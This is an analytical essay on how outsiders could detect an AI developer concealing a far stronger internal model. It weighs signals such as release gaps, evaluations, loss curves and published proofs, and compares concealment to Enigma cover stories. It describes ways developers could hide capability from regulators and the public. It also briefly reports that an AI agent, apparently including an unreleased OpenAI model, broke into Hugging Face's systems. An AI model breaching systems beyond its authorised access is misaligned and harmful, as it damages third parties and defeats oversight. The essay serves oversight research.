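# Which outside signals of AI capability would survive deliberate concealment by developers

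## What would a developer be hiding, and what do outsiders watch?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Outsiders cannot inspect everything these companies have built, so they judge by the models on sale, their test scores, data centres visible from the air, chip purchases, company filings and what employees say. Most of this evidence comes from companies that want attention, and it might be much less useful for judging a company that wanted to avoid attention.

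Suppose a leading developer stops releasing its best models. It keeps selling an older one, with modest improvements, and its customers notice nothing odd. Inside the company, a far stronger "hidden model" writes code, runs experiments and helps build its successor. The company conceals either that this model exists or how good it is.

A developer uses its computers for training and inference. Training builds or improves a model. Engineers feed it large amounts of data, set it tasks, and adjust its internal numbers according to how well it does. Inference runs the model to produce answers. A company with a popular chatbot runs inference for its customers, while a company with a hidden model also runs it for its own staff and their projects. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing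 organization". Released models normally pass through this stage first. Stix and colleagues expected a growing number of systems to stay in it, "possibly for the entirety of their service period".

### How far ahead internal models usually are

The capability gap is how far a developer's best internal model is ahead of its best public one, usually measured in months. Some gap is normal because testing takes time, so outsiders need to know its usual size to recognise an abnormal one.

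The dates for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, are unusually exact. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's test results, staff gained access to an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic published the document six weeks later, on 7 April. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, also puts the internal period at six weeks or more. Even then, Anthropic released the model only to a small group of partners, for defensive work, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

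Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Anthropic described it as a "Mythos-class" model that it had made safe for general use. The interval was therefore six weeks to disclosure and fifteen weeks to public access. It was longer for some subjects, because Fable 5 passed certain questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model.

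Developers sometimes kept models private for longer in the past. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get*, written for the AI safety group Redwood Research, say that OpenAI finished the main phase of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, secret for ten months. Competition has since shortened the wait. Buck guesses that access to one company's private information is now about as useful as knowing what well-connected outsiders will know in 2.5 months. This informal estimate covers safety methods and company attitudes as well as capability, and it comes with the caveat that if progress speeds up, far more can happen in two months.

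Developers never release some of their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers an internal system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding, longer autonomous tasks and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", the strongest version then in use outside the company, and as a smaller step than the one to Mythos Preview. Anthropic also admitted that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", so a developer may not know exactly how far ahead its own best model is.

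In the same month, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie where the hypothesis places them, and the model raised that lower bound to 67.2%. Outsiders could not use the model, but they knew that it existed and roughly what it could do.

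A gap of two to four months is therefore unremarkable, and OpenAI has kept a secret for ten months. To be remarkable, a hidden model would have to be further ahead than that, or hold its lead at a time when a few months mattered much more than they used to.

### Why hide a model, and why not

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the motives for concealment. Its author uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in every interesting field. The author assumed that companies rarely have internal models much better than their public ones, and asked why this might change. It may have changed already. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that by November 2026 sources were describing unreleased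 models as "far more powerful" than the public ones.

One motive for concealment is preventing theft. A hostile state that stole a model capable of automating research could quickly catch up with the leader. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) adds that a thief who wants to reach the frontier has to take the internal model, because the public one arrives months late. The risk of theft is a stronger reason to guard a model closely than to deny having one, since a developer can announce a model without putting it on general sale, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

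Competition gives developers a better reason for silence. The post's author expects competitors to redouble their efforts if they learn that one company's research has begun to accelerate, because the winner may take everything. Stix and colleagues describe the same incentive for the leading company. Automated research helps that company most, so selling access to its best model would give competitors the tool they need to catch up.

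A company's home government could push it towards secrecy by wanting the model for national security and imposing military-style secrecy on the project. Or the company might hide its progress from officials because it fears that the government would shut it down, slow it down or nationalise it. Public alarm over lost jobs or catastrophe would make intervention more likely, so the company would also have a reason to keep the public calm. The motive affects how outsiders might detect the model, because it determines whom the company most needs to deceive. A developer working secretly for its own government does not need to deceive that government, and may get its help in deceiving everyone else.

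But developers also have strong, ordinary reasons to be open. The post mentions founders who enjoy launching products, recruits drawn by a famous product, and investors who care about users and revenue. Hiring might matter less once AI does more of the work, but the need for money is harder to avoid. The post's guess is that an intelligence explosion would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, in the middle of a very wide range from $70 million to $2 trillion. It suggests that a company could earn some of this by selling weaker models or by giving a few rich industries limited access to better ones.

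To show that private investors can cover the rest, the post cites the Channel Tunnel at $21 billion in current money, the Gorgon natural gas project at $54 billion, and the $40 billion that OpenAI raised in 2025. These examples show that private investors can fund projects this large, but they are little evidence of whether investors would do so in secret. The Channel Tunnel's construction was public knowledge, while investors in a hidden model would have to either learn the secret or pay for something they hadn't been shown.

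One commenter on the post also doubted the premise. They thought this kind of intelligence explosion was unlikely because it seemed to require a sudden jump in ability, and steady acceleration was more probable. They also expected competition to limit the value of being slightly smarter, since cheap models can do much of what expensive ones do. The author replied that progress could be smooth inside a company and still look sudden from outside. If a developer releases a model every six months while its research keeps accelerating, each release is a bigger advance than the one before, even though nothing inside the company ever jumped. The commenter partly agreed but answered that slow, predictable acceleration would not feel sudden to anyone, and that a model's usefulness does not always rise in proportion to its ability.

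Much of this disagreement depends on the size of the lead. Buck and Anders think OpenAI could probably no longer withhold a leading model for seven months, because a competitor would release something as good and take its customers. They also think this pressure would ease for a company that was confident it was well ahead, for example because its AI was speeding up its research. If they are right, the temptation to hide a model grows with the lead. The post's author called a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning", which seems about right for the supposed case as well.

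### Degrees of concealment, and who is looking

Concealment comes in degrees. The mildest is non-release, in which the company says the model exists and perhaps publishes test results, but keeps the model to itself, as with Model 2. A company goes further when it does not disclose the model at all, as OpenAI did with o1 for most of a year. It tells no lies, but outsiders who never ask the right question do not find out. The most serious degree is active deception, in which a company denies having the model, understates its ability, or lays a false trail, meaning evidence produced to mislead outsiders. Like silence, deception removes evidence, but it also means outsiders can no longer take the remaining evidence at face value.

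A company can tell some audiences about a model and not others. Before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic let outside groups test it, including government organisations, so some officials knew about the model before the public did.

The public here includes independent researchers, journalists, customers and investors. They see what companies publish or sell, along with filings, satellite pictures and leaks, but some of them know much more than others. Buck, who hears a good deal from friends at the companies, still thinks an ordinary technical employee's knowledge is more than halfway from a well-connected outsider's to the chief executive's.

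Rival companies see all of this and also hear rumours. According to Buck and Anders, some of them follow rumours about their competitors so well that Buck often gets the best gossip about one company from people at another. Their researchers have also tried many of the same ideas, so they can tell a plausible rumour from a silly one. But the companies have strong reasons to keep what they learn to themselves.

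States can spy, question people under oath and demand documents, powers that nobody else has. Laws in California, New York and the European Union already require developers to report on risks from internal use. But governments have used little of their power. AI Frontiers complained in August 2025 that American policymakers were "flying blind" about internal models, and the tests that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran on new models were voluntary, so they could not cover a model that a company chose not to hand over. A foreign state has no such arrangement and must depend on its spies, though the post's author counts the likelihood that foreign intelligence services would find out among the more reasonable objections to the whole idea. A state that does find out may well not tell the public.

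### Weighing a sign

The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), separated two kinds of evidence that one party gives another about itself. A signal is something the sender can produce at will, whether or not it is true, such as a company's statement that it has nothing much better than the model it sells. An index is a sign that observers believe is tied to the facts and hard to fake, such as the electricity a data centre draws, since chips need power to compute. Jervis also pointed out that a sender who knows which indices the other side trusts will try to manipulate them. Everyday English calls both kinds signals, which does no harm as long as one asks how closely each is tied to the facts.

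How far a sign should change anyone's mind is a matter of arithmetic. The likelihood ratio of an observation is the number of times more probable it is if a hidden model exists than if none does:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if there is a hidden model) ÷ P(observation, if there is none)

Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. In an invented example, an analyst starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that a developer has a hidden model, which is odds of 1 to 19. The developer then goes nine months without a major release. The analyst thinks this would happen 60% of the time if the developer were hiding a model and 20% of the time if it were not, since training runs fail and launches slip. The ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 19 and the probability rises to about 14%.

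Now suppose the analyst instead sees a vast new data centre. A company with a hidden model would build one 95% of the time, but a company without a hidden model would still build one 90% of the time, to serve its customers. The ratio is barely above 1, so the probability stays close to 5%. The company's denial wouldn't change the probability either, if a liar would issue it as readily as an honest firm.

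The absence of evidence also has a likelihood ratio. If a hidden model had a 50% chance of leaking by now, and false leaks are rare, then hearing of no leak should roughly halve the odds that such a model exists.

Against a developer that is trying to hide, the value of any sign turns on three tests.

- **Does it depend on release?** Scores on public tests do, because outsiders can only test what they can use. A data centre stands there whether or not the company sells anything.
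- **What does suppressing it cost?** A developer that keeps quiet about a mathematical result loses only the credit. One that leaves its chips idle to keep its electricity use down loses the work for which it wanted the hidden model in the first place.
- **Does it show capability, or only resources?** Power use and chip purchases are evidence of compute, meaning computing capacity or work done, which engineers count in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The same compute could be running a brilliant model, a disappointing one, or an old one with many customers. The result on the zeta function bears on ability itself, and anyone with the right software can check the proof. But a checked proof establishes only that the mathematics is correct. For the claim that a model had found it, outsiders still had to trust Anthropic.

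## Which signals disappear when a developer stops releasing models?

Much of what outsiders learn about unreleased models comes from companies preparing to sell them. Before a launch, a developer wants to know whether people like the model, has to connect it to its apps, and usually lets a few outsiders test it. A developer that doesn't plan to launch can skip all of this without slowing the hidden model's work.

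### Traces of a coming launch

On model-comparison sites, known as arenas, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Developers enter unreleased models under code names because votes from strangers help them choose between versions. In late April 2024, an unexplained "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on the best-known of these sites, and similar entries followed. About two weeks after the first appeared, OpenAI released GPT-4o, and one of its researchers confirmed that a later entry had been a version of it. An arena entry is evidence of ability, since anyone can put hard questions to it. For the same reason, a developer wouldn't enter a model it was hiding. The evidence also becomes less useful quickly, because if no launch follows within a month or two, the company may have dropped that version.

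Model names found in software are weaker evidence. An app or API (the interface through which other companies' programs send requests to a model) needs a label for every model it can call. Engineers often add the label before launch, and hobbyists find it by searching through updates. The label suggests that a launch is coming, perhaps within weeks, but it doesn't show how good the model is, and it may stay in the code long after the company has changed its plans. Staff can use a hidden model through internal tools, so its name never has to appear in public software.

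Companies also test new models on a small share of their users or on invited reviewers. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes a feedback letter that the reviewer Theo Browne sent OpenAI before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. Browne found that the model could manage many helper agents on long tasks, but would stop to ask baffling questions about its own internal details. Two hours into building a video game level, it was waiting for Browne to tell it which of two obscurely named video files another agent used. A report like this covers weaknesses as well as strengths, and it stays accurate until the developer changes the model. But OpenAI wanted Browne's opinion because it was about to sell the product, and a developer can have its own staff test a model that only they will use.

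Outsiders learn very little when these launch traces stop, because the traces would be missing whether a company was hiding its best model or had nothing new to launch.

### Evaluations by permission

Outside evaluators sometimes get access to a developer's internal data. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

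METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether they mattered to its findings, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

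METR's main graph included some unreleased models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) noticed that two of them shared dates with public models and scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's latest rate. This is some of the best public evidence of the normal capability gap between a leading developer's unreleased and public models, and it exists because Anthropic gave METR access and then allowed the graph to be published. A developer with something to hide could refuse to do either. The last assessment would also become outdated quickly, because if METR's central estimate is right, six months of work at Anthropic now brings as much progress as a year used to.

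### Scores, documents and claims

New benchmark scores stop as soon as releases do. The research group Epoch AI combines many such scores into a single capability index, on which GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. If releases stopped, the last score would still describe its model but would soon be a poor guide to the developer's best work. The baseline that public models provide is also becoming less certain. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these models' capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

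System cards normally come out with the model. A company can publish a similar document about an internal model, as Anthropic did in its August risk report, but it chooses what to include. The public version of that report left a calmer impression than the private one, which didn't require anyone to lie. The public version acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, but put the gain at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a gain above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that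 catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Companies publish research to win credit and attract recruits, and sometimes announce a result long before they release the model behind it. AI Frontiers cites an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition in 2025, when its release was still months away. The announcement gave outsiders a real measure of a private model's ability. A developer trying to hide that ability could have withheld the result, although a fall in publication may itself attract notice. The work in a paper may also be months old by the time it appears.

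Executives' claims are the easiest signal to withdraw or reword. Stix and colleagues record that in March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Listeners could not tell how much of this prediction was based on observing an internal model and how much on extending a trend. They could check the forecast when its date arrived, but by then it was too late to give them early information about what the company had.

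### The pretraining-loss record

The most detailed voluntary disclosure so far concerns pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a test text, and then compute:

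loss = − average of ln(probability assigned to the correct token)

Lower scores are better. A model that gives the correct token a 25% chance scores 1.39 on it, and one that gives it a 50% chance scores 0.69. Researchers also call this score log-perplexity.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026, reported the loss that OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 achieved on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to adopt the measure as a basis for shared safety limits, and admitted that publishing it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand".

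Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to these figures, covering 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or seven times as fast. By the formula, the typical probability a model assigned to the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

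The loss figures do not show that OpenAI's models are improving seven times faster, because they leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points to GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the models plainly got much better. Since then, loss has broken from its old trend without a matching break in two broad capability indexes. A METR note, described in the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use extra output,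 such as longer reasoning.

The break may also have a mundane explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the backlog of improvements then arrived together. If so, the steep line may soon flatten, whereas it may get steeper if AI is producing the improvements. Mowshowitz also mentions that the shape of the graph could come from how OpenAI took the measurements, since the sample of code was small.

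Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) shared the company's loss curve and offered to work on common measures. Kaplan called loss "an excellent research tool" but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. According to Lorica, Anthropic pointed out that such a limit would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that developers could use the delay to find better ways of training.

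Outsiders can't rely on these curves to detect a hidden model, since they exist only because two companies chose to draw them. OpenAI included an unreleased model, which was further ahead than GPT-6.2. It could have left that point off and no outsider would have known, because the test code and the raw models are both private.

### How quickly the last reading ages

Suppose that a developer's last public model scores 160 on Epoch AI's index, and that releases then stop. Outsiders can estimate its best internal model by extending the trend:

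best internal score = last public score + internal lead at that time + yearly rate × years since

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the public frontier has risen by 14 points a year, while models without reasoning have improved by 6. The middle estimate uses an internal lead of 2 points at the last release and a rate of 14 points a year. The low estimate uses no lead and a rate of 6. The high estimate uses a lead of 5 points, about four months of progress at 14 points a year, and a rate of 28.

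| Time since last release | Low | Middle | High | Width of range, in months of progress at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 162 | 165 | 4 |
| 3 months | 161.5 | 165.5 | 172 | 9 |
| 6 months | 163 | 169 | 179 | 14 |
| 12 months | 166 | 176 | 193 | 23 |

After three months, outsiders can still make a useful estimate, because even the high estimate is only 12 points above the last public model, or about ten months of ordinary progress. After a year, the high estimate is 33 points above that model. The range of estimates is then 27 points wide, as large as the difference between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released more than two and a half years later. Error in the original score adds roughly 3 points either way, which matters a good deal at the start but much less after a year.

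A doubled rate has precedent. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger observes that the slope of OpenAI's trend roughly doubled that year and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. An outsider who had trusted Anthropic's old rate in the summer of 2025 would have been wrong within months. METR first estimated that the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time, doubled every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling about every three and a half months for models from 2024 onwards. Over a year, the first rate gives a threefold increase and the second a tenfold one, and METR could test those models, unlike a hidden one. If the hidden model helped to double the rate again after six months, the high estimate at one year would be 207 instead of 193.

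Competitors' releases help set the low end of the range. If companies with similar staff and chips keep gaining 14 points a year, the silent developer has probably not slowed to 6. These releases are much less useful for setting the high end, because the reason to suspect a hidden model is that the silent developer may have found something its competitors have not.

### Why weaker releases can mislead more than silence

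When a developer stops releasing models, everyone can see that the last reading is old. Suppose it instead releases a new model every three months, each scoring 2 points higher than the last. Arena entries keep appearing, evaluators keep testing, and every published score is genuine. After a year the public model scores 168. An analyst who adds the usual lead of up to 5 points will put the best internal model between 168 and 173.

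For the silent developer, the range after a year was 166 to 193. The analyst now seems to know far more, but the releases have established only a minimum:

best internal score ≥ best public score

They raise the bottom of the range from 166 to 168. The other 20 points came off the top because the analyst assumed the gap between internal and public models was still normal, which was the point in doubt.

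Slow progress would not arouse much suspicion, because it has many innocent explanations. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat for years. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on several measures, but not on WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A developer far enough ahead could also avoid looking slow by making each release about as good as its best competitor's model. It would keep most of its customers, and its public progress would look healthy, even if it never made a model score badly on purpose.

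A careful analyst would therefore count from the most recent evidence about the gap itself, regardless of how many models the company had released since. For Anthropic, that might be 29 October 2026, when METR's staff finished working with the company's internal data.

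## Would the hidden model's own work or accidents give it away?

A developer that hides a model can cancel the launch and turn away evaluators, but it still has to use the model to get a return on what it spent. That use changes things outside the company, such as prices, software and scientific knowledge. Outsiders may notice these changes, which become more visible as the company gets more out of the model.

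How badly this dilemma hurts depends on the kind of use. If each use has the same independent chance *p* of giving the secret away, then after *n* uses:

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each use of the hidden model carries a 2% risk of exposure, the company has an even chance of being exposed after about 35 uses. At a risk of one in a million, reaching an even chance takes almost 700,000 uses.

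### From private research to published science

AI research inside the company is the work least likely to expose a hidden model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes OpenAI's data on how its researchers used coding agents between January and August 2026. They gave the agents longer and harder tasks, though they rarely handed over high-level planning. The agents also took over some troubleshooting from internal support teams. Staff would notice such a change, but outsiders learned of it because OpenAI released the figures. The main product of such research is a better model, and if the company hides that model too, the public may see no result.

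Better and cheaper products are slightly more exposed. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that a company that only matches its competitors' releases could do so with small, cheap models and use most of its inference capacity for its own research. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) gives an idea of the possible savings. In just under four weeks, an internal research model made more than 30 open-source models for predicting and designing biological molecules about four times as fast on average. Claude Mythos 5.1 had earlier sped up seven such models by up to 2.5 times.

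A developer that did the same for its chatbot could serve the same customers with a quarter of the chips and use the rest for the hidden model. It probably couldn't save that much, because engineers have already worked hard to make commercial chatbots efficient. The developer might pass a smaller saving on to customers as a price cut, which would hardly look suspicious. Outsiders can confirm the improvement to the biology code by timing it before and after, but they can't tell from the code which model wrote it. They can compare the two Claude models' work only because Anthropic labelled it.

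Security findings are harder to keep inside the company. A flaw in shared software stays there until its maintainers fix it, and someone has to tell them about it. Anthropic reports that Claude first found programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries, which are shared code that encrypts data, and later found mathematical flaws in the algorithms themselves. One attack roughly halved the strength, in bits, of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme not yet in serious use. A maintainer who received a stream of such findings would ask where they came from. A company could avoid the question by keeping its deepest findings to itself, but the flaws would then remain in software that it probably uses too.

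Trading is even more exposed, since exchanges and regulators see the orders, though not whether a person or a model came up with them. Published science is the most exposed use, because the company shows the model's best work to the people most able to judge it.

### The mathematics of late 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The model proved that solutions to the three-dimensional equations can develop a singularity, a point where they break down, in finite time. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI called the model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" and said the effort had begun only a week earlier.

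On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more papers from its internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI sorted them into 372 groups and had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, the model succeeded about 9% of the time. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) notes that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent.

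The papers are direct evidence of a private model's ability. Mathematicians can read them, and a computer can check many of the proofs. Outsiders can also give the same problems to a public model and count how many it solves to roughly estimate the gap between the two models. This comparison works only for a while, because later models may learn the published answers in training. It can also be unclear whose ability the results demonstrate. Axios reports a dispute over whether the Navier–Stokes work drew on outside mathematicians' unpublished research.

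The work also needed little compute. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If the failures took about as much compute as the successes, all 4,000 attempts would total about 12,000 hours. That equals 12,000 customers each setting one hour-long task, which nobody would notice in the electricity use of a company with a popular chatbot. A model can therefore produce the strongest evidence of its ability with almost no outside sign of the resources it used.

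OpenAI decided whether anyone would see that evidence. It took advice from a group of mathematicians on how to release the papers, but it could have withheld them all.

A discovery in computer science later that month would have been even easier to hide. 3-SAT is a type of logic puzzle that asks whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest of these puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's model reached the same result independently, as the Russian news report *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) describes. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm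 for 3-SAT* (2026), dates its internal model's discovery of the core algorithm to 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic could have continued to say nothing about the discovery.

Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated when OpenAI's algorithm would start to beat exhaustive search. The algorithm is itself an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and the observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. It could therefore never have made a product faster or cheaper, so if both companies had kept quiet, customers and competitors would have had nothing to notice. But neither company could keep the result secret by itself. When two developers are close in capability, one company's publication also hints at what the other can do.

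A published proof can become an outdated measure of a model's ability as quickly as a benchmark score. Claude's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis in August came after an Anthropic employee who wasn't a mathematician asked it to "take a real stab" at the full problem. Anthropic says Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed, and then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 helper agents while the employee mostly sent encouragement. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced a full proof made with Claude. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Because an expert worked on it, this proof is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone. Even so, the August result was a poor guide to Claude's abilities by November, and outsiders learned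 this only because Alpöge chose to publish.

### How the Allies explained their luck

The Allies faced a similar dilemma in the Second World War. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, building on Polish work, learned to read many of the radio messages that German forces encrypted with the Enigma machine. The messages revealed the positions of submarines and the routes of supply convoys. But if the Allies attacked too many of these targets, the Germans would realise that someone was reading their messages and change their encryption.

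So the British invented other sources. Early in the war they presented the decrypts as reports from "Boniface", an imaginary spy with a network inside Germany. But some commanders had a low opinion of spies and took the reports less seriously than they deserved.

In the Mediterranean, the British wanted to sink the ships supplying the German and Italian armies in North Africa. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later led the official history of British intelligence, described the procedure in a 1993 lecture, *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*. Before an attack, commanders sent an aircraft or submarine to the right place without telling its crew why. The crew had to sight the ship and report it by radio in a message the enemy could intercept. This gave the Germans and Italians a good explanation for the attack, and the crew had no secret to reveal if captured.

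Sometimes the Allies had no time to arrange a sighting before they attacked. In *The Ultra Secret* (1974), Frederick Winterbotham, who organised the distribution of decrypts to commanders, describes one such attack on a convoy from Naples. To explain it, the Allies radioed congratulations to an imaginary agent in Naples, using a cipher they knew the Germans could read.

Luck could also spoil the plan. In June 1941 decrypts revealed the positions of German supply ships in the Atlantic. The Admiralty left two alone so that the losses wouldn't look too complete, but British warships came across both by chance and the Germans lost them too. The German navy investigated and concluded that Enigma was still secure. It had other explanations for the losses, including spies and direction-finding equipment. But Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, remained uneasy. In February 1942 the Atlantic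 submarines started using a version of the machine with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley Park could not read their messages for most of the year.

A cover source works by making each success almost as likely without a hidden model as with one, which brings its likelihood ratio close to 1. In an invented example, an analyst starts with a 5% suspicion that a company has a hidden model, then sees it make five unexpectedly good discoveries. If each is 1.5 times as likely with a hidden model as without one, and they are independent, the combined ratio is 1.5⁵, or 7.6, and the suspicion rises to 29%. If the company supplies a believable story for each discovery, lowering each ratio to 1.05, the combined ratio is only 1.3 and the suspicion rises to just 6%. The analyst might do better to count the stories, just as an enemy whose aircraft are nearly always well placed should arouse suspicion even if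 one well-placed aircraft would not.

A developer can hide a model more easily than the Allies could hide their codebreaking. A decrypted message about a convoy was useful only if someone acted on it, usually by attacking the people who had sent it, and that risked revealing that the code was broken. A hidden model can do its most valuable work on the company's own computers, so the company can go for months without needing a cover story. Eventually it will want to turn its lead into money or influence, and then it will face the same risk as the Allies. But if AI research has sped up as much as *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* warns it might, a few months of secrecy may be enough.

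### A clue in plain sight for fifteen years

Even when a hidden ability leaves a trace in public, outsiders may not understand it. In 1977 the US government adopted a cipher designed by IBM as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and many others relied on for decades. The government published every step of the cipher, including eight tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits of input into four bits of output. It did not publish all the reasons for its choice of numbers in the tables. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's codebreaking agency, had advised IBM on the design, and critics suspected that the NSA had built in a secret weakness.

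In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the results differ. If the cipher's tables turn one kind of difference into another more often than chance would, the attacker can gradually work out the key. The attack quickly broke several other ciphers, but DES was surprisingly resistant. Even the improved attack they published two years later needed about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, far too many to be practical. Biham and Shamir also found that small changes to the tables would have made DES much weaker.

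Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). The IBM team knew about the attack by 1974 and chose the tables to resist it. One of their rules was that if two inputs to a table differ in a single bit, the outputs must differ in at least two bits. After talking to the NSA, IBM kept its reasoning secret, because publishing it would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers and lost the United States an advantage over other countries.

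The tables had been public since 1975, so anyone could have checked them against that rule. Early analysts did find patterns in them, but without the theory they couldn't tell what the patterns were for, and some suspected a hidden weakness when the patterns actually made the cipher stronger. Later work also revealed the limits of what the designers knew. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published a different attack, linear cryptanalysis, which DES resisted less well, probably because IBM's team hadn't known about it.

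A hidden model could leave the same sort of trace in a product, perhaps an unusual training method or an oddly efficient piece of code. Competitors might copy it without understanding it, or credit it to a good engineer. They would probably recognise it once their own models could do similar work. That took fifteen years for DES and might take about one year for a model one year ahead of its competitors. The trace would then be too late to serve as a warning, though it would still help historians.

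### Could a victim identify the model?

A company can't choose its accidents the way it chooses which results to publish and which products to sell. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into the company's systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its models, one of them unreleased, were responsible.

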